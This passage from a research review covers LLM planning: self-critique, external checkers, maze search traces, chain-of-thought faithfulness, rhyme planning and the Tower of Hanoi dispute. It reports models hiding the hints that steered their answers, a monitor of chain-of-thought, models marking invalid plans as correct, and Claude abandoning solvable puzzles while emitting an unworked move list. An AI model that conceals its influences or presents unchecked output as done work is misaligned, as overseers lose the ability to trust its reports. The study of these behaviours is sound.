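Earlier results also show that models often fail to recognise unsolvable tasks. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, added an impossible condition to the goals of 100 Blocksworld tasks. Earlier models had generally recognised none of these as unsolvable. The reasoning model o1-preview recognised 27% and wrote a full but invalid plan for 54%. With obfuscated names, it recognised only 16% and wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible. In *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025), every model had difficulty with unsolvable tasks, but Llama 3.3 70B did best overall, largely because it recognised more of them.

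### Whether a model can correct its own plans

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested whether GPT-4 can find the flaws in a complete plan, which Self-Refine and Critic had done little to test. On 100 Blocksworld tasks, GPT-4 wrote a plan, received criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. It solved 40 tasks without criticism, 55 with its own criticism and 88 with criticism from VAL. Self-critique was better than no criticism, so the paper's statement that it seems to reduce performance is true only in comparison with VAL.

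*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* extended the test to other problems and found that self-verification harmed performance. One of these problems was graph colouring, in which the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. "Checker" in the table means a program that is always right, such as VAL.

| Problem | One attempt | Own criticism | Checker says only "wrong" | Checker names the first error | Checker picks from 15 attempts |
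|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |

Self-critique made results worse where GPT-4 rejected its own correct answers. It rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct obfuscated plans and usually replaced them with wrong ones.

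In ordinary Blocksworld, the greater danger was that it accepted invalid plans. In this later test GPT-4 accepted 19% of invalid plans, but in the 2023 experiment it had accepted 38 of 45, or 84%. The difference may come largely from how the researchers counted. The 2023 figure covers only the last plan for each task, and the process stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan. If GPT-4 has an independent 19% chance of accepting each invalid plan, the probability that it accepts at least one out of 15 is

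1 − 0.81¹⁵ ≈ 0.96

A moderate error rate on a single check can therefore lead to an unreliable process.

The paper also concludes that detailed criticism helps little more than simply telling the model its answer is wrong. The results for three of the four problems support this, but in Blocksworld, success rose from 60% to 87% when the checker identified the first error.

### LLM-Modulo and external checkers

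Many of the same researchers concluded that a language model should propose plans and leave other programs to judge them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe such a system:

1. The language model writes a candidate plan.
2. "Hard" critics check its correctness. One might be VAL, and another a program that adds up a travel budget. "Soft" critics, which can be language models, judge qualities such as style.
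3. If a hard critic finds an error, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
4. The system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

The system is sound if its hard critics are, but like other searches that rely on a model's proposals, it is not complete.

In support, Kambhampati and colleagues report that criticism from VAL raised success to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics. These figures come from the 2023 study by Valmeekam and colleagues. They cover only tasks that GPT-4 failed on its first attempt, 50 from each domain. GPT-4 solved about 34% of Blocksworld tasks on its first attempt, so solving 82% of the rest would bring the total to about 88%, which matches the result with VAL in the self-critique experiment. In obfuscated Blocksworld, success reached only about 10%, since GPT-4 rarely proposed a valid plan for VAL to accept.

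Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the system on scheduling problems, allowing up to ten rounds per problem. GPT-4o improved from 8% to 24% on travel itineraries, from 3% to 40% on trips between cities, and from 56% to 83% on finding a time for a meeting. The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring programs, so GPT-4o had up to ten attempts with feedback from the program that would grade it, while direct prompting had one attempt and no feedback. The gains show how much a perfect checker can help, but the two methods didn't use equal compute. Even a perfect checker helped little on trips with ten cities, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 8 of 200 problems without it and 15 with it.

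If someone can write the rules for a checker, a classical planner can often solve the task directly, and Kambhampati and colleagues agree that the planner is then far more efficient. They recommend LLM-Modulo for tasks with requirements that a planner's notation cannot express, and argue that critics are easier to combine than planners. A reasoning model can also propose the plans. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that adding external checkers further improved the results of o1 models.

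### Checking every action

In December 2025, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported large gains from self-critique without an external checker in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They gave the model precise instructions for checking a plan. For every action, it had to look up the preconditions, decide whether they held, and write out the resulting state. It could revise the plan up to ten times. The table gives the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Mini-Grid, a robot moves through rooms that contain keys.

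| Tasks | No criticism | Own criticism | Criticism from VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder tasks | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |

On the tasks with three to five blocks, self-critique also raised GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. It did not help the smaller Gemma 2 model in Blocksworld.

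These results look like the opposite of the earlier ones, but the experiments differed in several ways. GPT-4 had read the tasks in English with one solved example. Gemini read them in PDDL, usually with 16 examples, and had much more specific instructions for checking. Bohnet and colleagues tested the importance of those instructions by removing parts of the checking prompt on 1,000 tasks with three to seven blocks. Each row removes something more:

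| Checking prompt | Before criticism | After criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Without the domain's rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-step instructions | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only "verify the plan as chain-of-thought" | 56.1% | 57.5% |

A general request for chain-of-thought (CoT) added almost nothing, while exact instructions for tracking the state added about 24 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also tested with prompts from the earlier studies. In English, self-criticism raised its success rate only from 18.5% to 19.2%, or from 20.3% to 29.7% when the prompt included CoT. In PDDL with CoT, the rate rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. The newer model alone therefore doesn't explain the gains.

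Checking a plan is mostly execution, and written steps had helped most with execution in the experiments of Sprague and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues. The Critic agent had no written steps to follow. It had to judge whether an action was safe and valid, and the rest of its prompt was mostly about how to treat repeated errors.

One published example shows how a model can repair a plan without rethinking it. Block 1 starts on block 4, where it belongs, with blocks 2 and 5 above it. The other goals are to have block 2 on block 5 and block 3 on block 2. Gemini first tries to pick up block 2 while block 3 is on top of it. In its next plan, it moves block 3 first, but block 5 is now on block 3. Its third plan reaches the goal after six actions, but then it tries to pick up block 1 from the table, although the block is on block 4. The final plan is valid, but its last two actions needlessly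 lift block 1 off block 4 and put it back.

Self-critique took about six calls per task, compared with one for the baseline. The extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the improvement, because something still has to choose the right plan. In the earlier study, when GPT-4 wrote 15 plans for each Blocksworld task and a program picked the most common one, the success rate was 42%, two percentage points higher than with a single attempt.

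The remaining errors were mostly invalid plans that the model had approved. Having the model check each plan five times and take a majority vote raised success on three to five blocks to 89.3%, just below the 91.5% with VAL. But if VAL rejects every attempt, users know they have no valid plan to carry out, whereas a model that approves its own mistake gives them an invalid plan marked as correct.

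## Maze solvers trained on irrelevant reasoning steps

Bohnet and colleagues' gains from exact checking instructions suggest that the content of the written steps matters. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by training models on steps from a different problem. In mazes, these models did about as well as models trained on the right steps, and sometimes much better.

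### Mazes with a checkable search

Each maze is a grid of 30 × 30 cells, some of them walls. The model reads the positions of the start, the goal and the walls, and must write a path through adjacent free cells. The state in this planning task is a single position.

A*, a search algorithm from 1968, finds a shortest path by exploring the most promising cells first. It ranks cells by the classical planners' score *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the number still needed if there were no walls. It keeps an open list of cells it has found but not explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. At each turn it moves the cell with the lowest score from the open list to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it moves the goal to the closed list.

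Suppose the start is (1, 3), the goal is (2, 5), and walls block the cells to the right of the start and below it. The written trace then begins roughly like this, with *g* and *h* at the end of each line:

```
create 1 3 c0 c3
close  1 3 c0 c3
create 1 4 c1 c2
create 0 3 c1 c4
close  1 4 c1 c2
```

A* closes (1, 4) before (0, 3) because its score is 3 and the other cell's is 5.

A validator can replay such a trace line by line. It rejects the trace if a line is malformed, enters a wall, creates a cell that is not a neighbour, or closes a cell that is not on the open list. It also rejects traces in which the search never reaches the goal or the final path differs from the one the search found. The listed errors do not include closing a cell when another open cell has a lower score, so a valid trace is a legal search but may not follow A*'s order.

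Valmeekam and colleagues trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. One training set came from Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops. The other had walls placed at random on 30% to 50% of the cells. The tests added three more types: loop-free mazes from Kruskal's algorithm and from depth-first search, and open caves carved by a random "drunkard's walk".

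### Correct paths after invalid searches

The model trained on Wilson mazes with correct traces solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of its correct paths came after a valid trace. The model trained on mazes with random walls solved 56.2% of new mazes of that type, but almost one in five of its correct paths came after an invalid trace.

The reverse also happened in 8.2% of the Wilson-trained model's responses across all five types of maze. In these responses, the model followed the search rules but then wrote a different path from the one it had found.

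The link between valid traces and correct paths weakened further on longer searches. After training on a smaller set of mazes, with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, 87.9% of correct paths on new mazes with traces of similar length followed a valid trace. On mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, that share fell to 51.8%, and accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the algorithm's style but not its mechanism. But rare errors could explain the figures, as with the block towers. A single wrong line makes a trace invalid, even if it concerns a dead end and has no effect on the path. A trace of 4,250 tokens contains about 850 operations, so one error in every 1,300 operations would invalidate nearly half of all such traces.

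### Traces from other mazes

The swapped training set kept every maze and its correct path but paired each maze with the search trace of an unrelated one. The table shows the share of mazes each model solved.

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, no traces | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
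| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

None of the swapped models' traces was valid, because each described a different maze from the one being solved. These models must have worked out their paths in their hidden states or while writing the path. A trace that looks like an A* search therefore doesn't prove that the model found its answer by A*.

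Reinforcement learning widened the gap between accuracy and trace validity. It raised the accuracy of the random-walls model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own type of maze, while the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model trained on swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy on Wilson mazes and still produced no valid traces.

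Swapped traces may still have taught the models something useful. They show which coordinates are neighbours and how costs add up, which are the same in every maze. Their tokens also give the network more positions at which to compute. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. As they increased the share of swapped traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%.

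The swapped models may do better on unfamiliar mazes simply because they make fewer formatting errors. About a third of the traces from the models trained on correct searches failed because of a malformed line, compared with 10% and 4% for the two swapped models. A model that tries to search an unfamiliar maze can lose track of what it has written, and reciting a typical trace leaves fewer chances for error. On 100 grids with no maze, the Wilson model trained on correct traces found only five paths and often kept writing until it hit the limit of 32,000 tokens.

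Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a model with ordinary language training, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the searches written out in English.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

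They describe these results as largely consistent with the others, but the most striking finding did not hold. Swapped traces were worse than no traces on four of the five maze types. Correct traces helped most on depth-first mazes. On all three loop-free types, every correct path followed a valid search.

### Word problems with the wrong steps

Two of the same researchers, working with others, repeated the test in school mathematics. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial word problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained models of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. In the shuffled versions, they shuffled the tokens of each trace's first sentences together as one block. The percentages in the rows for these versions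 are the share of sentences shuffled.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Traces from other problems were useless on long problems, given that always answering zero would score about 15%, and slightly worse than no traces on short ones. The content of the traces clearly mattered here, but it did not have to be readable. Shuffling 10% of the sentences did no harm, even though no trace then passed the checks.

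Correct answers also became weaker evidence of correct steps as the problems grew. For the model trained only on correct traces, the share of right answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. Just over half of these invalid traces had no visible fault in form or arithmetic. Nearly all of those failed because a step used the wrong quantities, which a reader could notice only by comparing the step with the problem.

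The experiment is also relevant to planning, because a good solver has to choose which quantities to compute. Earlier researchers thought models were planning because such traces contained no unnecessary steps. Puduppully and colleagues point out that every training question asked for the last quantity in a chain, so a model could just compute towards the end. When they asked about an earlier quantity, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% in standard problems with 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant facts. Most of the extra steps continued along the old chain. They conclude that short traces are not proof of planning. Even so, over 90% of the correct answers to questions about an earlier quantity contained no unnecessary steps, so the model was usually selecting what it needed.

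### Whether reasoning models mention a hint

No validator exists for the free-form prose that large reasoning models write, so researchers use the narrower test of whether the trace mentions an influence that they know changed the answer. They call a trace faithful if it accurately describes what led to the answer.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to that option, another model judged whether the first model's reasoning described the remark as an influence. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 met this test 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek's comparable model without reasoning training. The rate depended heavily on the hint. R1 acknowledged the influence 25% of the time when a black square marked the correct option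 in the examples, and almost no model cited the user's reply "Are you sure?" as the reason for changing its answer.

Later figures vary just as much. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 freely downloadable reasoning models with six types of hint and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. R1's rate was 74.8%, compared with the 39% that Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2025. Young attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Two methods of judging the same responses also gave different overall rates, 69.7% and 82.6%. These tests show that traces often leave out a real influence, but the measured rate depends on the test as well as the model.

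*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that not every omission is unfaithful, because no step-by-step text could describe everything a network computes. Describing an influence is also different from using the text to compute. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that a trace can misdescribe the reasoning and still change the answer, or correctly mention a hint without affecting it.

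### When the computation needs the text

A model can use a hint about a professor's opinion without working anything out in writing, so its trace can at most report that it used the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that results should differ when a model has to work through the hint in writing.

METR gave models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues contained the answer in plain form, while others required a calculation or puzzle that the model could solve only with chain of thought. Among 21,272 responses that used the harder clues, METR found three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of solving it. Another model, which saw only the problem and the response, detected clue use 99.3% of the time and wrongly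 flagged about 4% of honest solutions.

This standard is looser than Chua and Evans's, because a model could pass by showing the calculation without stating that it came from a clue. When METR required models to mention the clue explicitly, they were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The prompts also pushed models to use the clues, which may have made them mention clues more often.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied the same distinction by introducing errors into correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B. They changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K's school math problems, 22.3% on the MMLU exam, and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of error differed between the datasets, but this does not explain the pattern, because changing only numbers led to a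 wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on difficult multi-step arithmetic.

The answers thus depended more on the text when the tasks were harder for the model. However, a low rate does not prove that a model ignored its steps, because it may have read the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu found that a small model trained on R1's reasoning passed on fewer errors overall.

Networks trained on enough mazes found paths without a relevant reasoning trace. This complicates the idea that long plans need written reasoning because each action changes the state for the next. However, the networks wrote each path one cell at a time, so they ran again for every cell and could use the path so far.

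### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

If a model can work out part of a plan without writing it down, researchers should be able to find that part in its activations. Huang and colleagues' probe on ACPBench-Hard had already shown that activations can contain information that doesn't appear in the answer. To establish that a model is planning, researchers must also show that it uses this information to choose what comes before the planned word.

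In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ends with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "starving rabbit". Features, which are patterns of activation that the researchers can link to a concept, were already active for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions.

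They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the result shows that such planning occurs but not how common it is.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a formal test. Suppose the model is about to write token *y*ₙ and will later write *y*ₘ. A feature that is active before *y*ₙ counts as planning for *y*ₘ if it meets two conditions:

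1. The feature promotes *y*ₘ, meaning that *y*ₘ is among the tokens whose probability it raises most.
2. Suppressing the feature changes *y*ₙ, changes at least one token between *y*ₙ and *y*ₘ, and removes *y*ₘ from the text.

If a feature promotes *y*ₘ but influences the output only just before *y*ₘ, the test classifies this as improvisation. By this standard, the small model Gemma 2 2B improvised its answer to the same couplet. On 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, the test found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the other 36.

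In one of the 13, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, with the code `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. When the model was about to write the comma after `marks`, a feature promoted the "1" that comes eight tokens later. With the feature suppressed, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the program failed.

Another example casts some doubt on the test. In a task that asked for a tetrahedral number, the test traced the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" near the start of the prompt. That word apparently comes before any mention of tetrahedral numbers. A network's state at one word cannot depend on later words, so the feature may have influenced the formula but could not have held a plan for it.

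### How far ahead the activations reach

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined rhyming couplets in more than ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In the largest models, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the rhyming word. In ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

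Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced its activations there with those from a poem with another rhyme, the model switched to that rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The same change had almost no effect on the other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which still relied on the last word of the first line.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports internal planning much more widely, in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and also changes rhymes by altering activations. The studies may differ mainly in where they intervened. Altering the last word of the first line can change the rhyme simply by changing the word the model has to rhyme with. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, under which the planned word must also shape the words that lead up to it, as when a model writes "an" because "accountant" comes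 next. It found that models often identify a rhyme early but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

Eight tokens is very little for a planning task, since it would cover roughly one Blocksworld action, such as "unstack the red block from the blue block." None of these experiments tested for a plan of many actions, which a network might represent more compactly than as a series of future words.

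Writing out its reasoning lets a model consider positions further ahead, but models do not always do so. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the moves that models considered in their reasoning about a board game. Most were the model's own possible next moves. Fewer were the opponent's replies, and for most models the number of moves considered dropped rapidly further ahead.

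## The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In one much-debated experiment, longer reasoning traces helped only up to a point, although they should help most on longer plans. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, found that reasoning models solved small versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi but almost none of the larger ones. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had solutions too long to write out and that others had no solution. They were right about both, and the Apple researchers removed those puzzles from a revised version. But the models had also failed on much smaller puzzles, and the dispute is mainly about why.

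### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A short rule solves every size. To move *n* disks, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

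*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the length of the plan. The other three puzzles grow more slowly:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, moving only forwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs and a boat for two |
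| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks in three stacks | roughly proportional to *n* |

The limit of three stacks makes this version of Blocksworld harder than the usual one, because a player can't start by laying every block on the table.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted the puzzle 25 times at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator checked the moves and accepted any valid plan.

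### Where accuracy collapsed

On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, neither kind solved any, even with equal token budgets.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. The scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, points out that Claude solved just under 80% of puzzles with seven disks and almost none with eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks and failed at nine.

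The models wrote longer reasoning traces as the puzzles grew. More surprisingly, the traces began to shorten close to the point of collapse, although the models were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty.

They also extracted every complete solution Claude tried in its traces. With up to four disks, Claude often found a correct solution early and then considered wrong ones. With five to seven disks, its later attempts were slightly better than its earlier ones, and with eight or more, almost none were correct. In the published example of this "overthinking", Claude repeated the same correct three-move solution six times. But it also noted that the description of the goal seemed to contain a typing error, which is a simpler explanation for at least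 part of the repetition.

### Whether the models ran out of space

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the experiment had tested how much the models could write, not how well they could reason. At about ten tokens per move, the list of moves alone takes this much space:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
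| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 13 disks or more, no model could have written the answer within the limit of 64,000 tokens. The revised paper leaves these sizes out. But the answer for eight disks takes only 4% of the limit, so a hard limit can't explain a collapse at eight.

Lawsen's first version put the limit at about seven disks, close to the observed collapse, by assuming that models write out the whole list of moves so far after each one. For eight disks, that would take about 326,000 tokens. Commenters objected that models don't do this, and Lawsen concedes in the second version that the collapse comes well before the limit. The simulator results support this, since with eight disks the first illegal move usually came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves.

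The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Lawsen had intended the comment as a joke and that it was full of errors. Claude Opus wrote most of it. A Bluesky thread, *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (2025), quotes Lawsen's explanation that the "obvious satire" turned out to look like papers people submit in earnest. But some of the comment's points are correct.

### Stopping before the limit

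Lawsen suggests in the second version that the models stopped early without needing to, and quotes one that broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, found more direct evidence by rerunning the Hanoi test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more disks, the model wrote that the task would take too many tokens and gave the correct algorithm. It then produced a wrong list of moves in the requested format without working it out. This behaviour would explain the shorter traces and the early illegal moves.

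Claude's drop in accuracy at eight disks also looks too steep to be explained by ordinary slips. If a model solves just under 80% of seven-disk puzzles and keeps making errors at the same rate per move, it should solve about 0.8² = 64% of eight-disk puzzles, because the plan is twice as long.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often six models gave up on Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, all of which fitted within the models' limits. Other language models searched the reasoning traces for statements that the task was too long or too complex to finish. The researchers call giving up in this way "context anxiety". The table shows the share of each model's failures that were of this kind.

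| Model | Gave up | Tried and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

Shojaee and colleagues used the two models that gave up most often for most of their comparisons, so much of the collapse they reported probably occurred because the models didn't attempt the plan. However, the figures combine all puzzle sizes, and models gave up more often on the largest puzzles, so giving up may account for a smaller share at eight disks.

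A model that gives up on a puzzle might have failed even if it had continued. Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, on correct reasoning traces that contained no statements about giving up. On puzzles with seven disks, a size left out of the training, the rate of such statements fell from 63% to 34%, but the model still solved only two of 30 puzzles, compared with one before training.

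### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Lawsen was also right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication of two of the Apple puzzles, give the exact condition. With *n* pairs and a boat for *k* people, the puzzle has a solution only if

*k* ≥ 4 or *n* ≤ 2*k* − 1

A boat for three can take at most five pairs across, but the original experiment used it for six or more pairs and counted every answer as a failure. The revised paper drops these puzzles because they need a larger boat, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure", but it doesn't say that the original versions had no solution.

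Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models had already failed with three pairs and a boat that holds two. That puzzle does have a solution. In the table, a1 to a3 are the actors and A1 to A3 are their agents.

| Crossing | In the boat | Direction | On the far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, a2 | over | a1, a2 |
| 2 | a1 | back | a2 |
| 3 | a1, a3 | over | a1, a2, a3 |
| 4 | a1 | back | a2, a3 |
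| 5 | A2, A3 | over | a2, a3, A2, A3 |
| 6 | a2, A2 | back | a3, A3 |
| 7 | A1, A2 | over | a3, A1, A2, A3 |
| 8 | a3 | back | A1, A2, A3 |
| 9 | a1, a2 | over | a1, a2, A1, A2, A3 |
| 10 | A3 | back | a1, a2, A1, A2 |
| 11 | a3, A3 | over | everyone |

The difficult step is crossing 6, which takes two people back and leaves no more people on the far bank than there were after crossing 1. A solver that always chooses the move that makes the most visible progress will not choose this one. But six people and a boat have at most 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, and 64,000 tokens is enough to examine them all. Neither the token limit nor an impossible puzzle explains why Claude typically made its first illegal move at about the fourth crossing when it could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks.

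One published trace suggests that Claude had trouble applying the safety rule. On a puzzle with only two pairs, it rejected several legal moves because it overlooked an agent who was present. It then accepted a plan whose third crossing left an actor with the wrong agent. The prompt contained a correct solution to this puzzle as an example of the answer format.

Chan found that models did much better on River Crossing with three pairs when the prompt used the puzzle's more common names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals". Sometimes they gave the right answer after their written reasoning had failed to find it, so they had probably memorised the solution. Unfamiliar wording also hurt performance in Blocksworld. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing, but Chan points out that solutions for three pairs are easy to find online. The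 models apparently failed to connect those solutions with the version about actors and agents.

In the replication, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-person boat, so the failure did not extend to every reasoning model of the time.

### Supplying the method or asking for a program

In another test, Shojaee and colleagues added an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt. The models then only had to carry it out, but accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. Chan argues that the models had already learned the algorithm, so supplying it gave them no new information, and they still had to write just as many moves.

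The revised paper answers this objection with a second test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar and needs fewer moves. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. But while the Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, the Checker Jumping algorithm involves trying each legal move and backtracking from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search. With four checkers of each colour, the solution takes 24 moves, but finding it this way can take many more. The result therefore doesn't show that models fail even when they only have to execute a finished plan.

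Lawsen instead asked models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. The test shows that the models knew the method, but it is weak evidence that they could plan, since the program is a standard textbook exercise and the computer carries out all 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues reject such tests for a similar reason. They wanted to measure reasoning, and a program's output doesn't show whether the model could have worked out the moves itself.

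### Asking for a few moves at a time

To test whether answer length was the problem, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves per request, starting each new request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. The number of tokens per request also fell once the puzzles became too hard, even though each request required only a short answer.

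This is good evidence that the length of a single answer was not the only problem. But splitting up the task made the puzzle harder in another way, because each new request gave the model a position without a record of how it got there. The model had to work out from the disks alone which part of the procedure came next. One error in 255 moves was also still enough to fail. Another team later completed a Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves by requesting one move at a time, so splitting up the task can work.

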